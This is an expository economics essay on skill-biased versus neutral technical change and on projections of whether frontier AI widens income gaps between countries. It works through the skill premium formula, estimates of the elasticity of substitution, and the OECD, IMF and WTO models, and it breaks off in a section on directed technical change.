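# Skill-Biased Technical Change and Whether Frontier AI Widens or Narrows the Gap Between Countries

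## What neutral and skill-biased technical change mean

Skill-biased technical change is a change in technology that raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of unskilled workers. The benchmark is neutral technical change, which raises the productivity of every input in the same proportion. Economists use "skilled" and "unskilled" to refer to workers' level of formal education, not their ability. They began using the idea of skill bias widely to explain why the pay of American college graduates rose faster than other workers' pay in the 1980s.

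Both ideas bear on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few firms in a few countries build and people almost everywhere can use. If AI raises productivity, whose income rises and in which countries will depend on which workers AI makes more productive, how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another, and who owns the technology.

### Neutral inventions

The vocabulary comes from the British economist John Hicks, who classified inventions in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) by their effect on the marginal products of labour and capital. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market it determines what the input earns. An invention is neutral if it raises both marginal products in the same proportion, labour-saving if it raises capital's marginal product relative to labour's, and capital-saving if it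 does the opposite. If output is Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labour, a Hicks-neutral invention changes only the multiplier A. At the old prices, firms have no reason to change their mix of machines and workers, and wages keep the same ratio to the return on capital.

Roy Harrod called an invention neutral if it leaves the ratio of capital to output unchanged at a constant interest rate. This is equivalent to technology multiplying labour alone, as in Y = F(K, A·L). Growth theorists mostly use Harrod's definition because it is compatible with steady long-run growth, while economists who study who gains from a technology mostly use Hicks's.

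Hicks's test holds the quantities of inputs fixed, but over a longer period they change, and a neutral invention can then shift relative incomes. It raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the larger capital stock pushes wages up and the interest rate down. The supply of skills also responds, because better pay for graduates leads more people to go to college. Hicks suspected that inventors look for ways to use less of whichever input has become expensive, and later economists developed this idea into the theory of directed technical change.

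Nobody can observe marginal products at fixed input quantities, so economists cannot measure an invention's bias directly. They infer it from changes in wages and employment over many years, which requires a formula.

### When a technology raises the skill premium

Suppose a country produces output Y with L unskilled and H skilled workers, and let A_L and A_H stand for how productive technology makes each kind of worker. The standard production function is:

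Y = [(A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A_H H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. It is the percentage change in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers that firms employ when the relative wage of the two groups changes by one percent. When σ is close to zero, firms need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, and when it is very large, they can substitute one for the other almost freely.

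In a competitive market each worker earns their marginal product. Differentiating Y with respect to H therefore gives the skilled wage:

w_H = Y^(1/σ) · A_H^((σ−1)/σ) · H^(−1/σ)

The unskilled wage has the same form, with A_L and L in place of A_H and H. Dividing the skilled wage by the unskilled wage cancels the Y term and leaves the skill premium:

w_H/w_L = (A_H/A_L)^((σ−1)/σ) · (H/L)^(−1/σ)

The H/L term is the effect of supply. Its exponent is always negative, so having more graduates per non-graduate always lowers the premium. The A_H/A_L term is the effect of technology. A Hicks-neutral improvement multiplies A_H and A_L by the same number, so the premium doesn't change. If A_H alone rises, the premium rises when σ exceeds 1 and falls when σ is below 1, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

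Technology that makes skilled workers more productive can lower their relative pay, because it also makes skilled work more plentiful. For example, new software might let each doctor in a clinic see twice as many patients. If doctors can take over much of what nurses do, the clinic will want more doctors and fewer nurses, and doctors' relative pay will rise. But if every patient still needs the same amount of a nurse's time, the clinic will have more doctor time than it can use and too few nurses, so nurses' relative pay will rise.

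At σ = 1.4, doubling A_H/A_L raises the premium by about 22 percent (2^(0.4/1.4) ≈ 1.22). At σ = 0.7, the same doubling lowers it by about 26 percent (2^(−0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.74). The table also shows results for a few other values of σ and the effect of doubling the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker.

| σ | Change in premium when A_H/A_L doubles | Change in premium when H/L doubles |
|---|---|---|
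| 0.7 | −26% | −63% |
| 1.0 | none | −50% |
| 1.4 | +22% | −39% |
| 2.0 | +41% | −29% |
| 4.0 | +68% | −16% |

A technology that augments skilled labour (raises A_H) is skill-biased only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a technology that makes *unskilled* workers more productive is skill-biased. Anyone who argues that AI will widen pay gaps because it mostly helps professionals is assuming, usually without saying so, that σ is above 1.

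The formula concerns relative pay. In absolute terms, a rise in A_H cannot lower unskilled workers' wages in this model, because total output enters their wage with a positive exponent. It can lower skilled workers' wages if σ is below the unskilled share of the wage bill.

If all countries have the same A_L and A_H, whether σ is above or below 1 determines the direction of a skill-augmenting technology's effect between countries as well as within them. A one percent rise in A_H raises output by one percent times the skilled workers' share of the wage bill, so if skilled workers earn 40 percent of all wages, output rises by about 0.4 percent. With σ above 1, the skilled share is larger where graduates are more numerous, so a skill-augmenting technology that reaches every country raises output by the largest percentage in the countries with the most graduates. With σ below 1, the pattern reverses,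 because the few graduates in a poor country earn a larger share of wages than those in a rich country. A neutral technology that reaches every country equally raises output by the same percentage in all of them.

### Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

Most later work starts from an estimate by Katz and Murphy (1992) in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They used wage and employment data on about 1.4 million workers from 25 annual rounds of the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. They sorted the workers into 320 groups by sex, education and years of potential experience.

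The college wage premium rose, fell and rose again between 1963 and 1987. College graduates gained about 8 percent on other groups between 1963 and 1971. Their real wages fell by about 10 percent between 1971 and 1979, more than any other group's, and from 1979 to 1987 they gained almost 12 percent on high-school graduates. Steady technical progress cannot by itself produce a fall followed by a rise, so an explanation also needed another factor whose pace changed.

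Katz and Murphy proposed the supply of graduates as the explanation. They first combined the 320 groups into two, "college equivalents" and "high school equivalents", and split the workers in between according to how each group's wages had moved. A person with some college counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. They then estimated the premium formula in logarithms, which makes the log premium a linear function of log relative supply, with a slope of −1/σ. They could not observe technology, so they used a steady time trend in its place.

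The estimated slope was −0.709, which means that one percent more college labour relative to high-school labour lowered the premium by about 0.7 percent. The slope equals −1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. The time trend was 0.033, which means that the premium would have grown by roughly 3.3 percent a year if supply had stayed constant. The relative supply of college labour grew by about 4.5 percent a year, enough to lower the premium by 3.2 percent annually, so the two effects nearly cancelled over the whole period. The premium moved because supply grew unevenly, slowly in the 1960s, fast for most of the 1970s and slowly again in the 1980s.

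Katz and Murphy called themselves "somewhat skeptical" of their 1.41 estimate of σ, which came from 25 yearly observations that are not independent of one another. Their standard error on the slope was 0.150, so within two standard errors on either side, σ could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.4, without allowing for the dependence between years. The equation explained about half of the variation in the premium and fitted poorly around 1980.

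Katz and Murphy also assumed different values of σ and calculated how demand for graduates must have changed to produce the observed wages. With σ at 0.5, demand grew fairly steadily. With σ at 4, demand growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and rose sharply in the 1980s. Both paths fit the wage and employment figures perfectly, so we can't choose between them using those figures alone. Katz and Murphy compared the results with measured shifts in industries and occupations. These shifts accounted for about a third of the demand growth that the trend required and showed little direct sign of an acceleration in the 1980s.

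Later estimates disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2020) collected 729 estimates from 76 studies, with a mean reported value of 1.9. After correcting for two statistical biases, it put the US figure at 0.6 to 0.9, which would mean that skill-augmenting technology *lowers* the premium. The journal version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), reports an implied mean elasticity of 4, with a lower bound of 2, so even Katz and Murphy's 1.41 now looks too low.

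The two biases distort estimates of σ in opposite directions in a regression like Katz and Murphy's, where the slope is the inverse of σ. Publication bias makes σ look smaller than it is, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results and slopes near zero tend to go unreported. Attenuation bias makes σ look larger, because errors in measuring labour supply push the slope towards zero. In the 2024 paper, publication bias has the larger effect.

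The published version is more credible, and most economists would have expected a σ above 1 anyway. But the same four economists' estimate moved from below 1 to 4 within a few years, so the uncertainty must be much wider than the standard errors in any single study. Havranek and colleagues also find smaller elasticities in developing countries, which complicates comparisons between countries. If σ is still above 1 there, the same skill-augmenting technology would raise the premium by less in a poor country than in a rich one. An increase in the supply of skills would lower the premium by more in the poor country.

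### Does skill bias fit the wage data?

Katz and Murphy's regression represents technology with a linear time trend. The trend stands for everything that supply does not explain, which could include much besides computers. The rival explanations at the time were weaker unions, a minimum wage eroded by inflation, and trade. Katz and Murphy checked trade and found that changes in imports and exports of manufactures had little effect on relative demand until the deficits of the 1980s. Between 1979 and 1985, these changes cut demand for women who had not finished high school by 2 to 4 percent, and affected most other groups less. These effects were tiny next to the growth in the supply of graduates. Even so, finding that trade mattered little does not show that computers explain the trend.

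Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, made the best-known case against the skill-bias account. They argued that if new computer technology was driving inequality up, inequality should have kept rising in the 1990s as the technology advanced, but it stabilised. They added that skill bias fails to explain how the pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups changed.

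There are signs of the same problem in Katz and Murphy's own figures. Women's average wages rose by about 8 percent relative to men's between 1979 and 1987, while the college premium surged. Among workers with one to five years of experience, the ratio of college to high-school pay jumped from 1.44 to 1.82, a much larger change than among older workers with the same qualifications. A model with a single price for skill predicts neither pattern. One can add separate demand shifts for women and for the young to account for them, and Katz and Murphy did think that demand had moved towards women.

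The estimates also imply faster productivity growth than the US had. With a trend of 3.3 percent a year and σ at 1.41, the premium formula implies that A_H/A_L grew by more than 11 percent a year. If college graduates had become more productive at that rate, total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) would have grown by at least 1.9 percent a year from that source alone. Actual US total factor productivity growth over the period was about 1.2 percent a year.

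Economists who still thought technology mattered replied by analysing tasks instead of workers. A task is a piece of work that produces output, and a skill is what a worker brings to it. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Computers help people whose work is analysis and persuasion. They have little effect on cleaners, drivers and carers, whose manual work is hard to write down as rules.

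Clerks and machine operators tend to be in the middle of the pay scale, so computers of this kind reduce demand for middle-paid workers. Pay at the top can then pull away from the middle while pay at the bottom stops falling further behind it, and a summary measure of inequality may barely change. This partly answers Card and DiNardo's puzzle about the 1990s, but it doesn't explain the racial pay gap or give a reason to dismiss the role of unions and the minimum wage.

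Daron Acemoglu and Autor turned the idea into a general model in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). In the model, production consists of a range of tasks, and low-, middle- and high-skilled workers each do the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of spending. A group's total pay then equals its share of the tasks multiplied by output, and its average wage is that total divided by its number of workers.

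Suppose that in such a model middle-skilled workers perform 40 percent of all tasks, and cheaper machines take over a quarter of these, leaving the workers with 30 percent of all tasks and raising output by 5 percent. The average middle-skilled wage becomes 0.30/0.40 × 1.05 of its old level, a fall of about 21 percent. Output would have to rise by a third to keep the wage from falling. In the full model, some of the displaced workers move into neighbouring tasks, so other groups bear part of the loss. In the two-input model, a technology that makes one group more productive never lowers the other group's wage, but here a technology can easily raise output while cutting a group's pay, even without an enormous rise in productivity.

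In a later restatement of the framework, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo give automation and new tasks the central role in recent labour market trends. They distinguish four kinds of technical change: technologies that make labour more productive at its existing tasks; technologies that make capital more productive at its existing tasks; automation, which moves tasks from labour to capital; and the creation of new tasks. AI could do any of these. A coding assistant that speeds up a programmer augments labour, while a system that answers customers' calls without an agent is automation. The same model may power both, so we cannot say whether AI is skill-biased without knowing how firms use it.

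The task framework also treats the ease of substitution between groups of workers as a result of how tasks are divided up, whereas the older model treats it as a fixed number. This seriously limits how far the estimates of σ apply, because they describe how US employers substituted between graduates and non-graduates while computers were taking over routine work. A technology that can draft a contract or write software affects different tasks, and there is no strong reason to expect 1.41, or 4, to hold for it. The premium formula is still the quickest way to see what an argument about AI and wages assumes, but it is a weak forecasting tool.

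### AI-rich and AI-poor countries

All of this describes a single economy. To compare economies, one has to decide which countries count as having AI. A country may be rich in ownership if its residents own the firms that build models, chips and data centres, rich in computing power if the data centres are on its territory, or rich in use if many of its workers and firms rely on AI for a large part of what they do.

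The United States is AI-rich by every measure, and many of the poorest countries are AI-poor by all of them, but many countries have a mix. A country with cheap electricity can host large foreign-owned data centres. A country with no data centres may have office workers who use AI every day, and a small state with a large investment fund may own a lot of AI stock but use little AI at home. Economic models usually divide the world into a "North", which is rich in skills and owns the technology, and a "South", which is everyone else. This convenient division assumes that ownership, computing power and use go together.

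The choice of measure also matters. The wage gap is the difference in earnings between workers in AI-rich and AI-poor countries, whereas the skill premium compares workers within one country. GDP per head measures what a country produces within its borders. GNI per head measures what its residents receive, after subtracting income that goes to foreigners and adding income from abroad.

These can move in opposite directions. Imagine a country in the South with a GDP of $5,000 per head, all of it income of its own residents, and wages of $3,000 per head. A foreign firm opens a highly automated business-services centre there, which adds $500 per head to output and puts some local clerks out of work. Wages drop by $100 per head. Local landlords and the tax office gain $50, and the foreign owners collect $550. GDP per head has gone up by 10 percent, GNI per head has gone down by 1 percent, and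 wages have gone down by more than 3 percent. If nothing changes in the North, the country has caught up a little in GDP and fallen further behind in both GNI and wages. (When a country rents AI from abroad instead of hosting it, the payments enter the accounts differently.)

Changes in the North can also move the wage gap and the GNI gap in opposite directions. Suppose AI replaces many well-paid Northern office workers while the profits from selling it worldwide go to Northern shareholders. Northern wages would fall towards Southern ones, narrowing the wage gap, while Northern GNI per head would rise, widening the GNI gap.

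## AI as a neutral gain that differs in size between countries

The simplest way to compare AI-rich and AI-poor countries is to estimate how much AI raises output from the same labour and capital, ignoring who gains within each country. Most official projections do this. They model AI as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) in each sector, and countries differ only in the size of the rise. A country gains little if it has few jobs that AI can help with, or few firms that use it. The usual advice is therefore to build digital infrastructure and train people.

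### From tasks to GDP

The method comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who applied a result called Hulten's theorem to a task-based model of production. According to the theorem, when something becomes cheaper to produce, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly that thing's share of GDP times the proportional cost saving:

TFP gain ≈ sum over tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving in the task)

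Firms also shift workers and spending in response. In an efficient economy, these shifts add almost nothing when the improvement is small, because a worker already added about the same value in any job.

Acemoglu estimated that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20 percent of the US economy and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of these tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a small TFP gain of roughly 0.7 percent after ten years.

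In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used. With 60 percent of tasks exposed, half of those profitable and a labour saving of 40 percent, they got a median gain of 6.8 percent, ten times his estimate.

AI isn't neutral in Acemoglu's own model. It automates some tasks and helps workers with others, and he expects it to widen the gap between capital and labour income. Hulten's theorem gives the total gain in output, regardless of who receives it. Other economists introduce neutrality later, when they enter a total calculated this way into a larger model as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP).

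### The OECD's model of AI and trade

The most detailed version is by economists at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, and Harvard's Growth Lab. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, calculate the productivity gain in each sector of each country over ten years as:

gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × increase in the share of firms using AI

They set the gain per task at 30 percent, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. The exposed share varies by sector and country, and the increase in use varies by country. To project use, they start from the number of firms that rely on AI in their core business today and assume it will follow the S-shaped path of an earlier technology. The slow path is based on electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones.

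Suppose that knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and software, make up 30 percent of a rich country's economy, and that 60 percent of their tasks are exposed to AI, compared with 30 percent in other sectors. Average exposure is then 39 percent. If AI raises productivity by 30 percent in the exposed tasks where it is used, and AI use rises by 35 percentage points, overall productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.39 × 0.35, or 4.1 percent. In a poorer country, these services might be 10 percent of the economy and AI use might rise by 7 points. Average exposure is still 33 percent, but productivity rises by only 0.7 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from adoption. Filippucci and colleagues find the same in their data. They estimate that if every country used AI as much as the United States, even those that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points of labour productivity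 growth a year, instead of about 0.1.

They then put the sector gains into a world trade model with 76 economies and 45 sectors, fitted to 2019 input-output tables. Each sector combines labour and capital with inputs bought from other sectors at home and abroad. Higher productivity lowers a sector's price, its customers adjust what they buy and from whom, and the model settles at new prices and wages in every country.

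Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI is a neutral shock, which lets a sector produce the same value added with less labour and less capital. They state that whether AI complements or replaces workers is "not directly modelled". They also don't divide labour by skill, so the model has no skill premium for AI to change. Pay can still shift between labour and capital, because sectors gain by different amounts and capital can't move between them.

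In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head across OECD countries. After a decade, incomes would be about 1 to 10 percent higher than without AI, depending on the country. With slow adoption and weaker AI, the range is 0.03 to 0.4 points a year, and with fast adoption it is 0.2 to 1.2. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. These figures include a multiplier of 1.5, applied outside the model, for the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

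Filippucci and colleagues model 76 economies but publish results only for the OECD and the G20, because they consider their estimates for the others too rough. So the best-known projection of how AI will affect the gap between countries gives no figure for any low-income country.

The results for India and China also depend on which estimate of AI adoption is used. A statistical prediction from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation put intensive AI use at 0.04 percent of Indian firms, while several less systematic surveys suggested that adoption in both countries was about 50 percent higher than in the United States. Filippucci and colleagues mostly report results using the higher figure, which moves India's gains from among the smallest in the group to among the largest, at 0.4 to 1 point a year. If India's gains are that large, AI could considerably narrow the world's income gaps,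 because so many people live there.

### Why cheap imports do not make up for low adoption

Consumers and firms in a country that hardly uses AI can still gain when AI makes imported software, banking and engineering cheaper. In the central scenario, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in some Central and Eastern European countries and an even larger share in parts of Latin America, where the domestic gain is small.

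Filippucci and colleagues tested whether imports could be enough by running the model once for each country, assuming that country adopted no AI and every other country adopted it as before. The median OECD country gained about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 percent over the decade.

The gain is this small because foreign AI lowers the world price of what a country sells as well as what it buys. A country that produces 100, exports 30 and imports 30 saves 1.2 if import prices fall by 4 percent. If its competitors' AI also lowers its export prices by 3 percent, it loses 0.9, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Its firms also lose customers at home to cheaper foreign rivals.

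Countries that specialise in what AI makes cheaper lose the most. Britain exports a lot of finance and Israel a lot of software. In the experiment, each loses about 0.2 points a year because it becomes less competitive, which is about a quarter of what it would gain by adopting AI. Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose, but because buyers can easily replace one country's oil or ore with another's.

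This experiment fits poor countries less well than rich ones. In the same model, AI lowers prices least in farming, fishing, construction and simple manufacturing such as textiles. A country that sells clothes and buys software and banking should see its terms of trade improve, since its imports get cheaper faster than its exports do. It would still gain little in total if it imports few such services. The warning about lost competitiveness applies mainly to countries that already export knowledge-intensive services or easily replaced commodities.

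Trade might also spread AI itself. A retailer that buys from an AI-intensive logistics firm may learn to use AI to manage its own stock. Filippucci and colleagues model this knowledge-spillover channel by raising a country's adoption in proportion to how much it buys from countries with higher adoption. The effect is modest when they base its strength on patent evidence. In a second version, they make it about six times as strong, so that adoption in Latin America rises as much as in the slowest EU countries. Mexico's gain then triples, and those of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica rise by 40 to 90 percent. Because the stronger effect was chosen to produce that rise in adoption, the result shows how much Mexico would gain from faster learning but is not evidence that faster learning will happen. The ranking of countries hardly changes even in this version.

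### The IMF and WTO projections

The International Monetary Fund's projection does include low-income countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, skip the experiments on individual tasks and start from an assumed ten-year TFP gain for the United States, 1.5 percent in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high one. They scale it for every other region:

region's TFP gain = US gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × exposure) × access

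Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of employment in occupations that AI could affect. Access is 1 unless a region has trouble getting chips, data and models.

In sectors that don't trade internationally, such as health and education, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and about 0.35 in low-income countries. The productivity gain in these sectors is therefore about a third as large in low-income countries as in the United States, and lower preparedness explains more of the difference than lower exposure does.

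| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies: Latin America, Middle East, Africa and others | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies: Asia, Russia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

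Cerutti and colleagues conclude that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries, but the ratio depends on which economies are compared. The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, which consists of eight countries including Bangladesh and Nigeria, and Europe gains about 1.6 times as much. The ratio exceeds two only in comparison with the "rest of the world", a residual group of mainly poor countries to which they assigned the low-income group's scores. If poorer countries other than China had only half the access to AI, their GDP gains would shrink by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to the highest level in its group would narrow the gap but not close it.

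The model by Cerutti and colleagues is more strictly neutral than the OECD model. In two of its three broad sectors, firms combine labour and capital through a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a fixed share of income, so no technology, however biased, can change the split between wages and profits there. All workers are of one type and earn the same wage in every sector of a region, and the model leaves out the replacement of workers. It also has no foreign ownership of firms, so it can't show profits from AI flowing from one country to another.

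In their results, AI helps health, education and other untraded services more in rich countries. These services become cheaper there relative to traded goods, so the dollar loses some real value against poorer countries' currencies. A comparison of incomes at market exchange rates would therefore show a slightly smaller divergence than the table does.

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) projects that by 2040 AI will raise incomes by 14 percent in high-income economies and by 8 percent in lower-income ones if the lower-income economies do not catch up. If they close half of the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, their gain would be 15 percent, slightly more than high-income economies get without catch-up. These totals also include AI's effect on trade costs, such as a cut of about a quarter in the cost of translation.

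The shock behind the WTO figures isn't neutral, though people often quote them alongside the IMF's. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the scenarios, models AI services taking over tasks from labour and distinguishes capital from three levels of skill. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), a presentation of the results, gives the real income gains without catch-up as 17.6 percent for capital, 7.2 percent for low-skilled workers, 2.8 percent for medium-skilled and 3.4 percent for high-skilled.

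The skill premium therefore falls, even though this is the scenario in which high-skilled work has the largest productivity gains. This is probably because those gains come from giving skilled workers' tasks to AI, while low-skilled workers keep most of their tasks and benefit as the economy grows. When modellers let AI favour some inputs over others, the effects within countries are much larger than a neutral model can show, and capital benefits most.

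Expressed as yearly rates, the three projections differ most in how wide they make the gap:

| Projection | Largest gain (points a year) | Smallest gain (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues, central case | 0.95 (top of the OECD) | 0.1 (bottom of the OECD) | about 9 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 0.53 (United States) | 0.27 (low-income) | 2.0 |
| WTO, no catch-up | 0.88 (high-income) | 0.51 (lower-income) | 1.7 |

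The gap within a group of mostly rich countries is, surprisingly, several times as wide as the gap between the United States and Bangladesh. This is partly because the first row compares single countries while the others compare group averages, but probably mostly because the teams represent adoption differently. Filippucci and colleagues project the number of firms using AI along an S-curve, and early in the curve a country that starts a few years late has only a small fraction of the leader's users. The IMF's model instead uses a preparedness score, which is only a little over twice as high for the United States as for low-income countries. Neither approach is obviously right, and the choice between them affects the projected gap more than anything about AI itself.

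### The AI that these projections assume

All of these projections are based on older AI. The weaker OECD scenario counts a task as exposed if a 2023 language model could make a worker at least 50 percent faster at it. The central scenario adds software built on such models. The experiments behind the 30 percent gain per task mostly gave people a chat or coding assistant. The IMF and the WTO both use a 2021 index of occupational exposure, which predates ChatGPT. The WTO takes its average productivity gain from Aghion and Bunel's 2024 estimate.

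These assumptions are now out of date. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A worker who hands over a day-long task saves far more than 30 percent of the time it would have taken.

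More capable AI raises the projected gains everywhere but needn't change the ratio between countries, because the formula multiplies the gain per task by the other factors. If the gain per task doubles, the OECD range goes from 0.1–0.95 to 0.2–1.9 points a year. The best-placed country still gains about nine times as much as the worst-placed, but the gap in points doubles. To change the ratio, AI would have to spread to different kinds of work, such as farming and manufacturing through better robots, or become so easy to use that lagging countries adopt it faster than they adopted computers. The IMF's exposure measure can't measure AI's progress, because it counts an occupation as highly exposed if it ranks above the median, however capable AI becomes.

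A larger shock also makes Hulten's theorem less accurate, because the theorem leaves out reallocation, which starts to matter. Filippucci and colleagues address this by feeding the shock into their trade model in small steps and recalculating after each one. This method doesn't solve the problem of AI that does a job alone, which is poorly described as a neutral rise in the productivity of labour and capital.

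### Are productivity differences between countries neutral?

In *The World Technology Frontier* (2006), Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman tested whether existing productivity gaps between countries are neutral. If rich countries used every input better by the same proportion, a single multiplier for each country would account for the gaps. Caselli and Coleman allowed for two, the productivity of skilled labour (A_H) and of unskilled labour (A_L), and calculated both for 52 countries.

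They needed two facts about each country, besides its stocks of capital and of each kind of labour. The first was the skill premium. Rearranging the premium formula gives the ratio of the two productivities:

A_H/A_L = (w_H/w_L)^(σ/(σ−1)) · (H/L)^(1/(σ−1))

The second was output per worker, which fixes the level of each. They set the elasticity of substitution σ to 1.4, in line with Katz and Murphy's estimate.

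Suppose a rich country has one skilled worker for every unskilled worker and a skill premium of 1.6, while a poor country has one skilled worker for every ten unskilled. If the two countries differed only by a neutral multiplier, the scarcity of skilled workers would raise the poor country's premium to about 8.3. Premiums are higher in poor countries than in rich ones, but far below 8.3. If the poor country's premium is 2.5, then in the formula only a lower A_H/A_L can be holding down demand for its skilled workers.

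Caselli and Coleman found that, across their 52 countries, richer countries use skilled labour more efficiently than poorer ones but use unskilled labour relatively less efficiently, and possibly less efficiently in absolute terms too. A single multiplier applied to both kinds of labour can't produce that pattern.

The size of the bias depends heavily on σ. In the example, A_H/A_L is about 66 times as high in the rich country as in the poor one if σ is 1.4, about 4 times as high if σ is 2, and only 1.2 times as high if σ is 4. Havranek and colleagues' recent mean estimate was 4, where the assumption of neutrality is nearly right. But they found smaller elasticities in developing countries, which would bring back some of the bias.

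Another objection concerns the interpretation of the numbers rather than their accuracy. A high A_H might reflect better technology for skilled workers, or it might reflect more capable skilled workers. Benjamin Jones argued for the second interpretation in *The Human Capital Stock* (2014), suggesting that a highly educated worker in a rich country may have far more skill than someone with the same years of schooling in a poor one.

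Federico Rossi used migrants to separate the two explanations in *The Relative Efficiency of Skilled Labor across Countries* (2022). Migrants who work in the same country but went to school in different ones face the same technology, so differences in their skill premiums should reflect the skills they brought with them. If graduates from poor countries had learned much less, relative to their less-educated compatriots, they would earn a much smaller premium abroad than graduates from rich countries do. Rossi found the differences were too small to explain most of the pattern, and concluded that skill bias in technology matters more than the quality of skilled workers.

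Migrants are not a random sample. Graduates who leave a poor country may be unusually able, which would make its universities look better than they are, and employers may ignore their degrees, which would make those universities look worse. To overturn Rossi's result, selection would have to be much stronger among graduates than among less-educated migrants, and stronger still for those from the poorest countries. That is possible but seems unlikely to explain the whole result. Rossi's "technology" is whatever remains after accounting for worker quality, so it includes management, the mix of industries and how firms organise work, as well as machines and software.

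Existing differences between countries can be skill-biased even if AI is not. But suppose AI makes skilled workers 10 percent more productive in both countries of the example. Skilled workers receive 62 percent of all wages in the rich country and 20 percent in the poor one, so even with identical adoption, output rises by about 6 percent in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one.

The neutral projections capture some of this, because a country with few professionals has low exposure. But Cerutti and colleagues measure exposure by counting jobs, whereas Hulten's theorem uses shares of cost. Skilled workers are half of the workforce in the rich country and 9 percent in the poor one. Counting workers would make the rich country's gain 5.5 times the poor country's, when the true ratio is about 3. If the jobs that AI helps are well paid, the IMF's method exaggerates the gap in output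 between countries.

More seriously, neutral models can overstate how much preparedness would help poor countries catch up. In the IMF's scenario of better preparedness, a poor country that improves its infrastructure, skills and laws gets a larger productivity gain from each exposed job, and nothing else about its economy affects the size of that gain. But if Caselli, Coleman and Rossi are right, firms in poor countries also get less out of their skilled workers than firms in rich countries do. In that case, if AI mainly makes skilled work more productive, broadband and training would not be enough to give poor countries as large a gain from AI as rich countries get.

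## AI designed for the workers of rich countries

Caselli, Coleman and Rossi argue that technology in rich countries favours skilled workers. The usual explanation is profit. Firms develop technology for customers who will pay for it, and most of those customers are in rich countries and employ educated workers. Economists call this theory directed technical change. They call a technology inappropriate if it was designed for the skills and conditions of rich countries and works less well elsewhere. Applied to AI, the theory implies that poor countries could fall further behind even if their firms had the same access to AI as firms in California.

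### How profit steers invention

Hicks thought that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention". In 1964 Charles Kennedy turned this idea into a model in which firms choose the mix of labour-saving and capital-saving inventions, along a fixed frontier, that cuts costs fastest. William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that nobody in the model pays for research, and that there is no reason for the frontier to stay fixed as firms move along it. *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) explains that economists at the time had no good way to model firms that choose their technology for profit. Growth theorists developed one around 1990.

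Acemoglu rebuilt the theory of directed technical change, first in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) and then more generally in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). An inventor pays a fixed cost to develop a new machine, patents it and sells it at a markup. Each machine works with either skilled or unskilled workers, and two effects influence which group the inventor chooses. The price effect, the only one in Hicks's and Kennedy's earlier work, makes it more profitable to develop machines for the group whose products are more expensive, usually the scarcer group. The market-size effect makes it more profitable to develop machines for the larger group, because more workers can use them.

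An increase in the number of graduates therefore has two opposite effects on an inventor's profits from serving them. There are more users for each machine, but what the graduates produce gets cheaper. Gancia and Zilibotti (2009), in *Technological Change and the Wealth of Nations*, give a simple version:

profit from a skilled-worker machine ÷ profit from an unskilled-worker machine = (N_H/N_L)^(−1/σ) · (ZH/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

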